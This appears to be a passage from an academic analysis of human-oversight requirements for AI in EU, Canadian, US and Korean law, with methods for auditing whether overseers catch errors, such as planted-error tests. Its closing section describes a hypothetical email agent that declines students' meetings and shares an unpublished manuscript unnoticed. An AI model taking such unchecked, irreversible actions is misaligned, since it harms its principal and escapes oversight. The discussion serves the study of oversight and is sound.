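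Some errors call for an overseer who looks at many decisions together. A recruiter who compares one man with one woman can rarely tell whether gender affected their scores, however careful she is. An analyst has much better evidence if she sees that the share of women among successful applicants has fallen since the company introduced the system. She can't tell which women should have got the job, but she can have the model changed or withdrawn without needing to judge any individual application better than it does.

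## Which causal role the legal texts require

Most of Article 14 of the AI Act fits Baum and Laux's claim that human oversight is always a corrective role, because it requires that people be able to override or stop a system that otherwise keeps running. Paragraph 5, which covers remote biometric identification, does not fit the claim. Remote biometric identification systems recognise people at a distance, typically by comparing faces on camera with a database. Under the text on the European Commission's site, a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

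### Two confirmations for every match

Suppose a football stadium uses such a system to keep out banned fans. Cameras compare each visitor with a set of photographs, and stewards turn away anyone the system matches, but only after two members of staff have checked the match. If both are absent, the system still produces matches, but the stewards can't turn anyone away because of them. By the test of absence, the two therefore have a constitutive role, although the article that gives them this role is headed "Human oversight".

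The drafters may have had false matches in mind. Suppose 40,000 people come to a game and ten of them are banned. The system recognises nine of the ten and wrongly matches one innocent visitor in a thousand, so it raises about 49 alerts, of which about 40 are wrong. If each checker accepts 90% of the right matches and 10% of the wrong ones, and their mistakes are unrelated, which is an optimistic assumption, the stewards will turn away about seven banned fans and usually nobody else. If the checkers could only veto matches and were too busy to do so, the stewards would turn away about 40 innocent people.

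The rule protects visitors only against wrong matches, so nobody has to confirm that the system was right to let someone through. A steward who personally recognises a banned fan doesn't need the two confirmations either, because she isn't acting on the system's identification.

On the simplest reading, paragraph 5 is a counterexample to Baum and Laux, because the legislators required a constitutive role and called it oversight. The structure of the paragraph supports this reading, since it sets out what "the measures referred to in paragraph 3", the oversight measures, must achieve. Recital 73 of the Act describes the double confirmation as an "enhanced human oversight requirement". Article 26(2) also requires competence, training and authority of the people to whom a deployer assigns oversight.

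Paragraph 5 requires the confirmation "in addition" to what the earlier paragraphs require, so the stadium would still need an overseer under paragraphs 1 to 4. That overseer might notice that the system wrongly matches Black visitors more often than white ones and switch it off. The two checkers see one face at a time and could easily miss this. Someone defending the claim could therefore read the confirmation as an extra safeguard alongside oversight, not as part of it. But an addition to oversight can itself be oversight, just as a day guard required in addition to a night guard is still a guard.

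We could also split the events at the stadium into two processes. Identification runs by default and ends with a match, so the checkers are not part of it and can reject its results. Turning a visitor away is a later process, in which the checkers' approval is constitutive. Baum and Laux allow for this reading, since they list "a confirmation of an otherwise autonomous process" among corrective contributions. However, they also treat a mandatory sign-off as constitutive if the output can't take effect without it, and a match that nobody may act on until it is approved has hardly taken effect. To call the checkers corrective, we would have to end the process before anything happens to the visitor. We could reclassify almost any required approval as corrective in the same way.

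The counterexample therefore seems to be the best account of the text. Baum and Laux write that they don't aim to explain the Act's own terms, so one paragraph of a statute can't refute their definition. But the paragraph does count against their conclusion that "legal and ethical" oversight is structurally bound to the corrective role, because the EU's legislators didn't use the word "oversight" that way. Baum and Laux can still propose that lawyers adopt that usage.

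Whether the two checkers are necessary in practice depends on how the stadium carries out the rule. If the software hides each alert from the stewards until two people have logged a confirmation, the stewards cannot act on it without the checkers. If the alert goes straight to the stewards' phones and a staff manual tells them to wait, a steward can still act before anyone confirms it, even though the law forbids this. Paragraph 5 requires measures that "ensure" the confirmation, which favours the software lock, although paragraph 3 also allows measures that the deployer carries out.

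Under Recital 73, the two people who confirm may come from different organisations, and one of them may be the person operating the system. Automatic log entries of both confirmations could be sufficient.

### The exception for police and borders

Systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum are exempt from the double confirmation only if the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. But the exemption covers the uses in which a false match can lead to arrest or deportation.

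Paragraphs 1 to 4 still apply in these cases, so a police force needs people who can override a match, even if two people don't have to confirm it. Articles 5(3) and 26(10) of the Act also forbid law enforcement authorities from basing decisions with adverse legal effects solely on the output of remote biometric identification. An arrest therefore needs evidence other than the match, and in practice an officer will probably have to assess that evidence. Neither provision requires a second officer, or requires the first to verify the match separately.

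### When a person takes the decision anyway

Article 14(4)(b) mentions decision-support systems, so the legislators evidently expected humans to oversee those too. But Baum and Laux's judge, who receives a risk score before she decides on parole, has a constitutive role. She may also be the only person who looks at the score, in which case nobody else could be the overseer.

Under Article 14(4)(d), an overseer must be able to decide not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. These verbs presuppose different arrangements:

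- *Not using* the system means that the judge decides without asking for a score.
- *Disregarding* the output means that she has a score and decides as if she didn't.
- *Overriding* it suggests that the output would otherwise take effect.
- *Reversing* it suggests that the output has already taken effect.

Only declining to use the tool and disregarding its score apply literally to the judge. She has nothing to override, because a score of "high risk" doesn't keep anyone in prison by itself. When people say that a judge overrode the score by releasing a prisoner rated high risk, they only mean that she disagreed with it.

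Paragraph 4 joins the verbs with "or" and applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so the provider of a decision-support tool can probably comply with point (d) without building an override button. The judge's office already gives her the power to ignore the score, so point (d) adds almost nothing for such tools. Protection has to come mainly from points (a) to (c), which cover understanding the tool, automation bias and interpreting the score. That would explain why the drafters mention decision support in the point on automation bias.

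If we treat the scoring as a separate process, a judge who can only disregard scores is a user of that process and has no corrective role in it, because disregarding a score doesn't prevent or change it. The score stays in the file, where the next judge may read it, and the tool will score later prisoners by the same method. The judge would have a corrective role if she could correct a wrong conviction date and have the score recalculated, or have the tool suspended. Article 14(4)(e) points towards such a role, since it covers intervening in the system's operation and stopping it.

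Baum and Laux's view implies that a court that gives its judges a score but no way to correct it, report a fault or suspend the tool has decision-makers but no overseers. Someone other than the judge could serve as overseer. In their diagram, an overseer can act on the AI system, the person who decides, her interface and the surrounding organisation. For example, a court administrator who finds that judges follow the score in 97 cases out of 100 could have the software display the prisoner's file before the score.

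A decision-support tool can also start making decisions without any change to the model. Suppose a benefits office gives its officials ten days to decide each claim, and the system's recommendation takes effect if they miss the deadline. Officials who are on time notice no difference, but the system now decides every claim they don't get to. An official who rejects a recommendation in time literally overrides it, because it would otherwise have taken effect. An inspector should therefore check what happens to a recommendation that nobody acts on, even if the brochure calls the system "decision support".

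### Canada: a role that depends on the stakes

Many countries have some rule about human involvement. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) mentions Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa, whose requirements are less specific than the EU's. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal institutions but not private companies, is more detailed.

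According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers systems that assist an officer as well as those that decide alone. An agency therefore can't avoid the directive by having an official make the final decision. Critics think Article 22 of the GDPR can be avoided this way.

Section 6.3.11 of the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)*, as amended in April 2023 and reproduced in AGORA, requires the system to allow for human intervention "when appropriate, as prescribed in Appendix C". Appendix C ties the human role to four levels of impact, although the section read alone seems to describe only a corrective power. At levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, a person has to make the final decision, which is a constitutive role. The directive thus covers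 both corrective and constitutive roles under one heading, "Ensuring human intervention", and which one applies depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do.

Section 6.3.7 requires training that enables employees to "review, explain and oversee" the system's operations. An official who makes the final decision at level IV may well be one of these employees, and the directive doesn't assign deciding and overseeing to different people. It also doesn't specify how closely she may follow the system's recommendation. Officials proposed revisions in November 2024 (GCcollab, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, 2024), so the wording may have changed since.

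### Colorado and California: review after a complaint

Colorado repealed its 2024 AI law before it ever applied. The governor signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, on 14 May 2026. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

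Suppose a landlord in Denver uses a scoring tool and turns down a tenant. If the score materially influenced the decision, the landlord has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. The tenant may then request "meaningful human review" and reconsideration, which the landlord must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained and have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. She must also have enough information to understand the output, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and not "default to the system output".

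Colorado's law doesn't require a person to take part in the original refusal, or to look at it afterwards unless the tenant asks for a review. It therefore requires a corrective role that begins only with that request. The reviewer corrects decisions but isn't an overseer in Baum and Laux's sense, because their overseer monitors a system and notices problems herself.

She doesn't fit their three modes of correction well either. Her correction isn't synchronous, because she acts after the refusal has taken effect. It isn't asynchronous as they define it, because asynchronous correction changes only later outputs, and she can reverse the decision that harmed the tenant. We could instead treat the reconsideration as a new process, which can't produce a result without her. Her role would then be constitutive in the new process and corrective towards the first. So the taxonomy can describe such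 an appeal, but only if we draw the boundaries between processes carefully.

The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. According to Byte Back (2026), a blog by the law firm Husch Blackwell, the August 2026 draft would require reviewers to be independent of the original decision-maker where feasible and protected from pressure by managers. It would also forbid them to use automated decision-making technology for the review. This ban concerns how reviewers think as well as what they can change, since it aims to keep their judgement separate from the system's output. The draft presumes that review is commercially reasonable when someone faces a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need such as housing.

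The degree of human involvement also affects whether the Colorado law applies at all. A tool falls outside the law if its output is a *de minimis* factor, one too small to matter. The August draft offered two tests for this. The first depends on factors including whether the decision-maker saw the primary evidence or only the output, and whether her judgement was independent. The second is whether the output played a "significantly smaller role" than the other information she analysed. ZwillGen, a law firm, thinks companies might be able to argue that a tool has no material influence if somebody reviews every output alongside the inputs and judges independently.

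Adding a reviewer does not by itself remove the duty to give notice, however. In a model notice drafted by the Colorado Attorney General (2026), an employer tells a software developer that an automated system helped to decide against her promotion and that two human reviewers reviewed the decision. She can't tell from the notice whether the reviewers had to approve the result or could only object to it.

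These rules were not final at the public hearing on 26 October 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that a revised draft of 6 October still goes beyond the statute. He asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties or, failing that, a grace period or staged dates.

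California's final regulations, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, are closer to Article 22. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they apply only if a business uses a tool's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Human involvement means that a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to "make or change the decision". A business covered by the regulations must generally let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it.

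The words "make or change" don't clearly separate the two causal roles. A recruiter who must sign every rejection can meet California's test, but it seems that a recruiter with a veto who opens every file before the emails go out can meet it too. Under the test, the recruiter must have reviewed the case and been able to change the result, but the rejection doesn't have to wait for her approval.

A company that operates in several places may find that the same hiring tool falls under some of these laws and not others. If its recruiters carefully read every application and can change every result, the tool is probably outside Article 22 and California's regulations. Colorado's law might still cover it, and it remains a high-risk system under the AI Act.

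### South Korea and the US weapons directive

Some texts leave the causal role almost entirely open. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires businesses that provide high-impact AI to arrange for human management and supervision of it. "Supervision" suggests someone who watches a running system and can step in, but the phrase would also fit an official who approves every output. It doesn't mention a veto, a stop button or a deadline.

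The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in January 2023, requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention, and it doesn't require a person to approve each target. The human judgement can therefore lie in the decision to launch the weapon in a particular area for a particular time. That decision is constitutive of the attack as a whole, because the attack can't happen without it, but it need not be constitutive of any single strike. An operator who can call the weapon back also has a corrective role, and the directive permits designs with or without this ability.

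What the phrase requires depends largely on the word "appropriate". It could justify requiring a person's approval for a drone over a city but not for a ship's defence against incoming missiles, where a person would be too slow. This flexibility also makes it hard to say which design the phrase would rule out.

### One concept or several

| Text | Causal role required | Added standard | What it leaves open |
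|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(1)–(4) | Mainly corrective, though the person who decides may also be the overseer | Effective oversight by people able to understand, interpret and stop the system | Whether the power to disregard advice is enough |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Constitutive for any action based on a match | Two competent, trained people with authority, who verify separately | What each has to examine |
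| GDPR, Article 22 | Constitutive if the decision is to escape the prohibition; corrective after a permitted automated decision | Real influence on the result | How much influence |
| Canada's directive (2023 wording) | Constitutive at levels III and IV; no direct involvement needed at I and II | Trained employees | How closely an official may follow the system |
| California's regulations | Either role can take a tool out of scope; otherwise an opt-out or a corrective appeal | Ability to interpret the output, and review of other information | Whether the decision has to wait for the person |
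| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Corrective, on request after an adverse outcome | Authority, training, primary evidence, no defaulting to the output | What is commercially reasonable |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Unspecified, perhaps corrective | Management and supervision | Who acts, when and with what powers |
| US weapons directive | Judgement over the use of force, but no set role for each target | An "appropriate" level | When the judgement takes place |

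Legislators evidently use several concepts, and they use the same term for different causal roles. "Oversight" covers both a veto and a required confirmation in one article of the AI Act. "Intervention" means a possible correction at one Canadian impact level and a final human decision at another. In the GDPR, it is something a person can ask for after an automated decision.

Nearly all the texts require at least that somebody be able to make the result different. This shared requirement is too weak to define oversight, because a clerk who makes decisions without any AI also meets it.

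The choice of role seems to depend more on practical considerations than on a theory of oversight. The legal texts require approval where a wrong decision is especially serious and the cases are few enough for people to check, as with biometric matches and Canada's higher impact levels. Where a system produces too many outputs, or produces them too fast, legislators tend to require only a power to intervene. Colorado also considers the cost to the business and requires review only of decisions that somebody contests. The exception for police and borders doesn't fit this pattern, since it can remove the double confirmation where mistakes are most serious.

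Baum and Laux's claim is therefore better as a recommendation to legislators than as a description of enacted law. Their categories are useful for reading the texts because they distinguish requirements that the laws describe in similar words. A company that used its Colorado procedure in the EU would have a reviewer who waits for complaints, but Article 14 calls for someone who can detect errors that nobody has complained about.

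## How compliance with oversight duties can be assessed

Suppose an inspector is checking whether two banks comply with the oversight duties in the AI Act. As in the earlier loan example, each bank decides on 300 applications a day. At the first bank, letters wait for the loan officer's signature, while at the second they go out after an hour unless the officer vetoes them. The inspector gives each officer old files containing ten wrong decisions, and each officer finds nine.

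The banks do equally well on this test but protect applicants very differently. The first officer sees every file, so she will stop about 90% of the mistakes if she stays as careful as she was during the test. The second officer has time to read only about 60 of the 300 files before the letters go out, so he will stop about 18% of the mistakes if they are scattered at random. The inspector's test suits an officer who sees every case, so it was the wrong test for the second bank.

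Baum and Laux call clear descriptive categories "a precondition for assessing whether systems meet regulatory requirements" because the criteria for effective oversight differ between constitutive and corrective roles. An assessor who hasn't identified the role can't choose the right test. Baum and Laux don't list the criteria, but the two bank examples suggest some of them. An assessor would mainly check how well the first officer reads the files, and for the second officer would also check which files he gets to read in time.

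### Judging the results alone

A court might instead count how many wrong refusals reach applicants, regardless of which role anyone has. This is close to how *Keeping an Eye on AI* measures effectiveness. By this measure, the second bank's oversight is poor if 82 out of 100 known errors get through its process.

This is right about the labels, since a judgment doesn't have to use the words "on the loop". But the court still needs to know what happens to a letter when nobody acts. If its expert introduces errors at both banks and counts the incorrect letters sent after one hour, about 240 of the first bank's 300 letters will still be waiting for a signature, and the expert would credit the officer with stopping mistakes she hasn't reached yet.

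Oversight is supposed to reduce risk, so the court also needs a baseline to compare the results with. At the second bank, it can ask what would happen without the officer. The letters would go out with all their errors, 18% of which he prevents. At the first bank, the sensible comparison is with a version of the system that sends its letters automatically, which the bank doesn't have. If the court simply removed the officer from the picture, no letters would go out and no applicant would receive a wrong refusal, so an officer who catches 90% of the errors would seem to have made things worse. To choose the right baseline, the court must know that the letters wait for her signature.

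A count of wrong letters also can't be used to assess compliance before a system is in use, when the provider already has to comply with Article 14. The second bank can't use the count to work out what to change, either. Its officer reads files as well as his colleague at the first bank, so more training would achieve little. He needs a longer window, or a way to find the files that are most likely to be wrong.

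Baum and Laux's claim therefore holds if "categories" means an accurate causal description, since even a test of results requires one. The claim is too strong if it means that an assessor must always decide which label applies. When a process has unclear boundaries, it may be enough to know what it releases, when, and who could have stopped the release.

### Describing the process to get an easier test

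If the test depends on the role, companies have a reason to describe it in a way that suits them. The second bank might state that its officer "reviews and approves" lending decisions and offer the 60 files he opens as evidence. He catches 90% of the errors in those files, but that figure leaves out the 240 files he never opens.

The same worry arises before any testing, when a provider classifies its system. Adding a person isn't enough to escape the high-risk rules, but Article 6(3) of the Act takes some systems listed in Annex III out of the high-risk class. One of its conditions covers systems that aren't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object that providers judge this for themselves, with no authority checking in advance, and that people may over-rely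 even on a system meant only to support them.

An inspector can check the causal role a person plays in a company's decisions, rather than rely on the company's own description. For example, she can run a copy of a bank's software for two hours while the officer does nothing, and see whether letters to applicants still go out. If the bank responds by actually holding every letter until someone signs it, it hasn't cheated, because its applicants now get the protection of a required signature.

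Checking is harder if the default changes with circumstances. For example, the first bank's software might release unsigned letters whenever more than 200 are waiting. An inspector who tests it when few letters are waiting would conclude that no letter goes out without a signature. She should also read the release settings and search the logs for letters that nobody signed. The inspector, rather than the bank, should decide what counts as the end of the process.

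### Checklists and experiments

Once the inspector knows the role, she needs a method for assessing compliance. In their 2025 paper on compliance testing, Langer and colleagues expect the methods to fall between simple checklists and experiments with real overseers. They give three sample checklist items, all close to the wording of Article 14. The table adds what a bank might show as evidence for each item and what could still be wrong.

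| Checklist item | What the bank could show | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer knows about her tendency to trust the system too much | A signed sheet from a training session | She trusts it too much anyway |
| Her training enables her to understand what the system can and can't do | A certificate | The training covered last year's version |
| A stop button lets her intervene | The button | She doesn't notice problems in time to press it |

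Any auditor could work through such a list in a day. A longer list would catch more problems, but Langer and colleagues point out that it has no natural end. One could add the skills an overseer must have, or the maximum length of a shift. It is also unclear how often an auditor should repeat the check, or whether she should wait for signs of trouble.

A completed checklist can reveal little about the quality of a review. Under the employee form in the State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), a reviewer should be able to say honestly before releasing AI-assisted work, "If this is wrong, it's on me — and I'm okay with that." This may well make a conscientious employee look again, but it only establishes who will take the blame and doesn't show whether she found any mistakes. The form isn't an audit tool, and Oregon asks for more detailed risk identification and review requirements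 for uses it flags as higher-risk.

In an experiment, overseers would monitor a system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they noticed wrong outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode the outputs they should have. Researchers could also compare designs, for example by giving two groups of overseers different explanations of the same outputs. Such experiments give much better evidence of effectiveness, but they are expensive, and someone trained in psychology or human-computer interaction has to plan the study and interpret the results. Findings from one bank may not apply to another, or to the same bank after a software update or a change of staff. Reliable conclusions about a design feature such as explanations often take several studies, so Langer and colleagues suggest that requirements may have to rely on meta-analyses. A small company without a compliance department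 could find the process so uncertain that it gives up on using AI.

They suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist gives an unclear result. Combining them is sensible, but an unclear result seems to be the wrong trigger. A bank that meets every item on the checklist gets a clear result, yet it might still have an officer who signs everything. It would be better to require an experiment where mistakes do serious harm or where the logs look suspicious, such as when an officer agrees with the system 999 times out of 1,000. That doesn't prove carelessness, since the system may be right, but it is a good reason to test whether the officer would catch an error.

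Both methods require an auditor to know which outputs are wrong and how many wrong outputs are too many. A misread payslip is clearly an error, but people often disagree about whether a refusal was unfair, and there is no ground truth for how few errors are "safe enough". Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always explain afterwards why its approach was the best possible one.

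### Proving automation bias

The hardest item on the checklist to assess is the requirement in Article 14(4)(b) that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias explicitly. Awareness is a state of mind, but that alone doesn't make the duty unenforceable, because courts do establish states of mind, such as intent in criminal cases. A provider that breaches the duty can face a substantial fine.

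It is less clear what the provider has to achieve. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 requires effective oversight, and that a warning about automation bias can't meet that standard if nobody has checked whether it works. They expect some providers to argue instead that a paragraph in the manual is enough, since the Act requires only that overseers be *able* to remain aware of the bias. They also extend the duty to deployers through Article 26(2), because the causes of automation bias include workload, tiredness and the working environment, which the bank controls rather than the software firm.

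They then suggest that an overseer's automation bias could be evidence that the provider or deployer failed in its duty. The inference is weak if the duty is to make overseers aware of the bias, because people who know about the bias still show it. The inference makes more sense if the duty is to reduce the bias, which is how Laux and Ruschemeier would like courts to read Article 14. On their reading, the provider would have to use measures that research has found to work, and a court could look at what happened as well as what the manual contained.

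Proving that the bias occurred would still be difficult. Say the first bank's officer signs a refusal based on a misread payslip. She may have trusted the system too much, but she may also have been interrupted, or misread the payslip herself. Court cases often concern a single decision, which is rarely enough to tell these explanations apart. An experiment could re-enact her working conditions, but it would be very expensive. A standard psychological test might one day be cheaper. The best-known test for unconscious prejudice, the Implicit Association Test, is not an encouraging precedent, because psychologists still disagree about how well it predicts behaviour.

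Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert testimony is the only viable method for now. A psychologist could examine what the bank told its officer about automation bias and look at the time stamps of her decisions. If she signed 300 letters in 20 minutes, she spent an average of four seconds on each, and an expert could easily explain why that is too short for a meaningful review. Longer times are much weaker evidence that she reviewed the files carefully, since a file may stay open for five minutes while she is away from her desk.

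This method also favours whoever can pay for experts. The CJEU relies heavily on the evidence that the parties submit, and in earlier cases with uncertain science it considered the experts' credentials, their fields and whether they worked for public or private institutions. A bank can usually produce a well-qualified psychologist more easily than a rejected applicant can.

Showing that an overseer was wrong to follow the system also requires knowing the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier illustrate the problem with a tool that selects candidates for job interviews. Its provider counts the results as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool invites four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the results are unfair by the provider's standard. The employer's overseer may still judge them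 fair. He isn't bound by the provider's threshold, because he has to protect fundamental rights, and EU non-discrimination law has so far relied more on context and judicial intuition than on fixed percentages.

A simpler problem with the example is that the numbers are tiny. If the tool had invited one more woman, the two rates would have been equal. With a thousand men and a thousand women and the original rates, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, and the overseer would have much more to explain. But a larger sample would not resolve the disagreement about which standard applies. That disagreement is even harder to resolve in legal proceedings, because only another legal procedure can decide whether a judge's ruling was correct.

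Because the Act names only automation bias, it also gives providers an incentive to make overseers too distrustful of a system's outputs. A provider might design its screens so that overseers readily reject outputs, which would look like success in any test that counts only the errors they miss. This would harm the deployer and the people whose correct results are overturned, so an audit has to count wrongful overrides too.

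A bank that passes on all these points may still breach the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that, after SCHUFA, a decision can count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR even when the provider and deployer have met their duties under Articles 14(4)(b) and 26(2) of the AI Act, because the person overseeing the system may still have followed it on the decisive point.

### Official guidance and standards

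Companies have some official guidance on assessing compliance, though little of it is final. The most practical so far is a guide to Article 14 from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), which is not legally binding. AESIA suggests that systems have a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces wrong outputs to test whether people notice. In one example, a system that proposes insulin doses for patients with chronic illnesses uses this mode to propose an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to spot the problem, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one.

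The provider would build this mode, and the deployer would use it before launch and for training. AESIA wants it available only in test environments, since a wrong dose planted in real operation could reach a patient. That restriction is right for insulin, but it inflates the results, because a doctor who knows she is being tested will look harder. The guide also has no minimum number of planted errors and no pass mark.

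AESIA asks deployers to document whether a person is in the loop or on it, and wants the system to record both the action it proposed and the one the person finally chose. An inspector could use that record to see how often the person's choice differs from the system's proposal. But the guide's categories differ from Baum and Laux's. "In the loop" means that a person intervenes in every action, and "on the loop" means that she can reverse actions afterwards. The second bank's officer fits neither category, because he sees only some of the decisions but can stop them before they take effect. If the bank had to choose one of the two categories, it would misdescribe him, and an inspector who relied on that choice could easily use the wrong test.

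AESIA also generally recommends having a person in the loop for high-risk uses, even when there are many decisions, and is wary of on-the-loop arrangements because the harm may be hard to undo. Baum and Laux think that a well-run corrective role can protect people better than a routine approval. These views disagree less than they appear to, because AESIA's argument is about corrections that come too late. That argument is convincing for an injected dose of insulin, which can't be undone, but less so for a veto before the letter goes out. AESIA's recommendation goes further than Article 14, which requires a person's confirmation only for biometric identification.

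A European standard will eventually be used alongside the guide. A system that conforms to a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements, but only once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal (iTeh Standards, *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, 2026). As of October 2026, the only published standard for the Act's high-risk requirements was EN 18286, which covers quality management.

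The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. The German standards body, DIN, published it as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August and took comments until 7 October. The Spanish guide still refers to Part 1 of the series as the part on oversight, but iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists Part 1 as covering only logging.

The table of contents published by DIN suggests that the drafters also expect the requirements to depend on what the person does. It has separate clauses for retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. These are all corrective arrangements, and there is no separate category for a person whose approval is necessary. The closest is a clause on remote biometric identification, which covers "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs". If the final text keeps this, a system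 would probably need a software lock, not just an instruction telling staff to wait for confirmation.

Other clauses cover how quickly someone must react and what to do when real-time intervention is technically infeasible. One clause covers awareness of automation bias, and another covers testing for it. The testing clause could go beyond the wording of Article 14(4)(b), in the direction Laux and Ruschemeier recommend. They want standards to refer to the current state of research, so that companies have to keep up with it, and suggest a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. They consider experiments a possible "gold standard" but doubt that anyone will want to require them for every high-risk system, given the cost.

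ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), is also relevant. This international draft was open for public comment until February 2026, and its stated scope covers all types of organisations. As guidance, it may help a bank organise its oversight, but following it doesn't create a presumption that the bank complies with the AI Act.

The Commission's further guidelines, on the high-risk requirements and on the duties of providers and deployers, would be the natural place to explain how to assess oversight. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, on a Cypriot website, lists them among the Commission's plans for 2026, but the Commission had apparently not published them by early December. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026) reports that even the draft on classification came out only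 on 19 May, after a missed deadline in February.

### An audit with planted errors

The two banks can't wait for the final standards if they want to be ready by December 2027. An inspector, or the banks themselves, could already carry out a useful audit. It would start by establishing what happens when each officer does nothing, because that determines most of what to measure.

| | Officer who has to approve each letter | Officer with an hour to veto |
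|---|---|---|
| Check of the software | Can any letter go out without a signature? | Does a veto really stop the letter, even in the last minute? |
| Likeliest failure | She signs without reading | The wrong decision never comes to his attention |
| Where to plant errors | Among the files waiting for her signature | Among all 300 decisions, including those he may never open |
| Main result | Share of planted errors she refuses to sign | Share of planted errors he vetoes in time |
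| Useful breakdown | Results early and late in the day, and time spent on each file | Share of errors he opens, and share of those he recognises |
| Cost to record | Delays, and correct letters she holds back | Correct letters he vetoes |

Assessors can find out whether an officer would stop defective decisions only by planting some among those she reviews, because a log full of approvals looks the same whether she checked every file or none.

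Suppose the first bank has decided that its officer should catch at least 80% of serious errors. (This has nothing to do with the 80% rule for selection rates, and the AI Act contains no such target.) The inspector plants 20 wrong decisions, and the officer catches 14, or 70%. It looks as though she has failed. But with so few errors, luck plays a large part, and a 95% confidence interval shows how large. One common method, named after the statisticians Agresti and Coull, first moves the result slightly towards 50%:

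adjusted rate = (14 + 1.92) / (20 + 3.84) ≈ 0.668

margin = 1.96 × √(0.668 × 0.332 / 23.84) ≈ 0.189

The interval runs from about 48% to 86%, so the test doesn't show whether her real detection rate meets the target. Any result from 13 to 19 out of 20 would be inconclusive, and only a perfect score would show that she meets it.

If the inspector plants 100 errors and the officer catches 70, the rate is the same but the interval shrinks to about 60% to 78%. The whole interval is now below 80%, so she has failed. To show that she meets the target, she would have to catch at least 88. The second bank's officer, who never opens most of the files, would catch about 18 out of 100, far below any reasonable target.

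If the inspector planted all hundred errors in one day's work, however, more than a quarter of the files would be wrong, and the officer would soon realise she was being tested. With five a day she might not notice, but the test would take 20 working days. The bank could shorten it by testing five officers at once with 20 errors each. That would measure how well the bank's oversight works overall, but not whether a particular officer is competent, since one might catch every error and another only half.

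For loans, the test can take place during normal work without the danger that worries AESIA, because the bank can invent the applicants and no real person would receive a wrong letter. The inspector should also include invented applications that the system has decided correctly, since otherwise an officer who refuses to sign anything would catch all the errors. The inspector should choose the errors, for example from past complaints, because the bank could choose ones that are too easy to spot, such as an applicant aged 140.

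Invented applicants can only test for errors that someone can recognise in a single file. They don't show whether anyone would notice that refusals of self-employed people had doubled since the spring. To test the analyst responsible for spotting this, the inspector would have to alter a month of results in a copy of the data and see whether and how soon the analyst reports the change. This tests an asynchronous corrective role, which the officer's 70 out of 100 doesn't measure.

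The consequence of an inconclusive result depends on who has the burden of proof. If the authority must prove that the bank's oversight is ineffective, 14 out of 20 isn't enough to act on, and the bank benefits from running small tests. If the bank must prove that its oversight works, the same result counts against it, and it has a reason to plant more errors. The second rule seems better, because the bank controls the software, the records and the officer's time. The Amsterdam court took a similar approach when it expected Uber to show what its reviewers had done.

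The target matters as much as the number of errors. If the bank had aimed for 60%, the officer who caught 70 out of 100 would have just passed. The right target depends on how much harm a wrong letter does and how easily the applicant can get it corrected, and no statistical method can determine that target. The bank should at least have to record its target before the test, since afterwards it could always pick one that its officer had met.

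## Whether rules set in advance count as oversight of AI agents

At both banks, each loan decision ends in a letter that an officer can stop before it goes out. An AI agent's work has few such stopping points. An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, often over many steps, such as searching an inbox, editing files and sending messages. Baum and colleagues give the example of a secretary agent that manages correspondence for a woman who leads a research group. It sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines unimportant requests and passes on whatever needs her attention. It handles dozens of items an hour.

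Suppose an AI agent handles 40 messages an hour for eight hours a day. If the person overseeing it spends 30 seconds approving each action, approvals take her two hours and forty minutes a day, and she might as well answer much of the mail herself.

She could instead read a summary every Friday, but this can be too late. Each meeting the agent declined that week may have clashed with another appointment or been about something minor. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals went to students who wanted supervision, which she regards as one of her main duties. The agent may also have sent an unpublished manuscript to six people who each had some reason to see it. None of these actions looked wrong on its own, and she can't get the manuscript back.

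### What people do with approval requests

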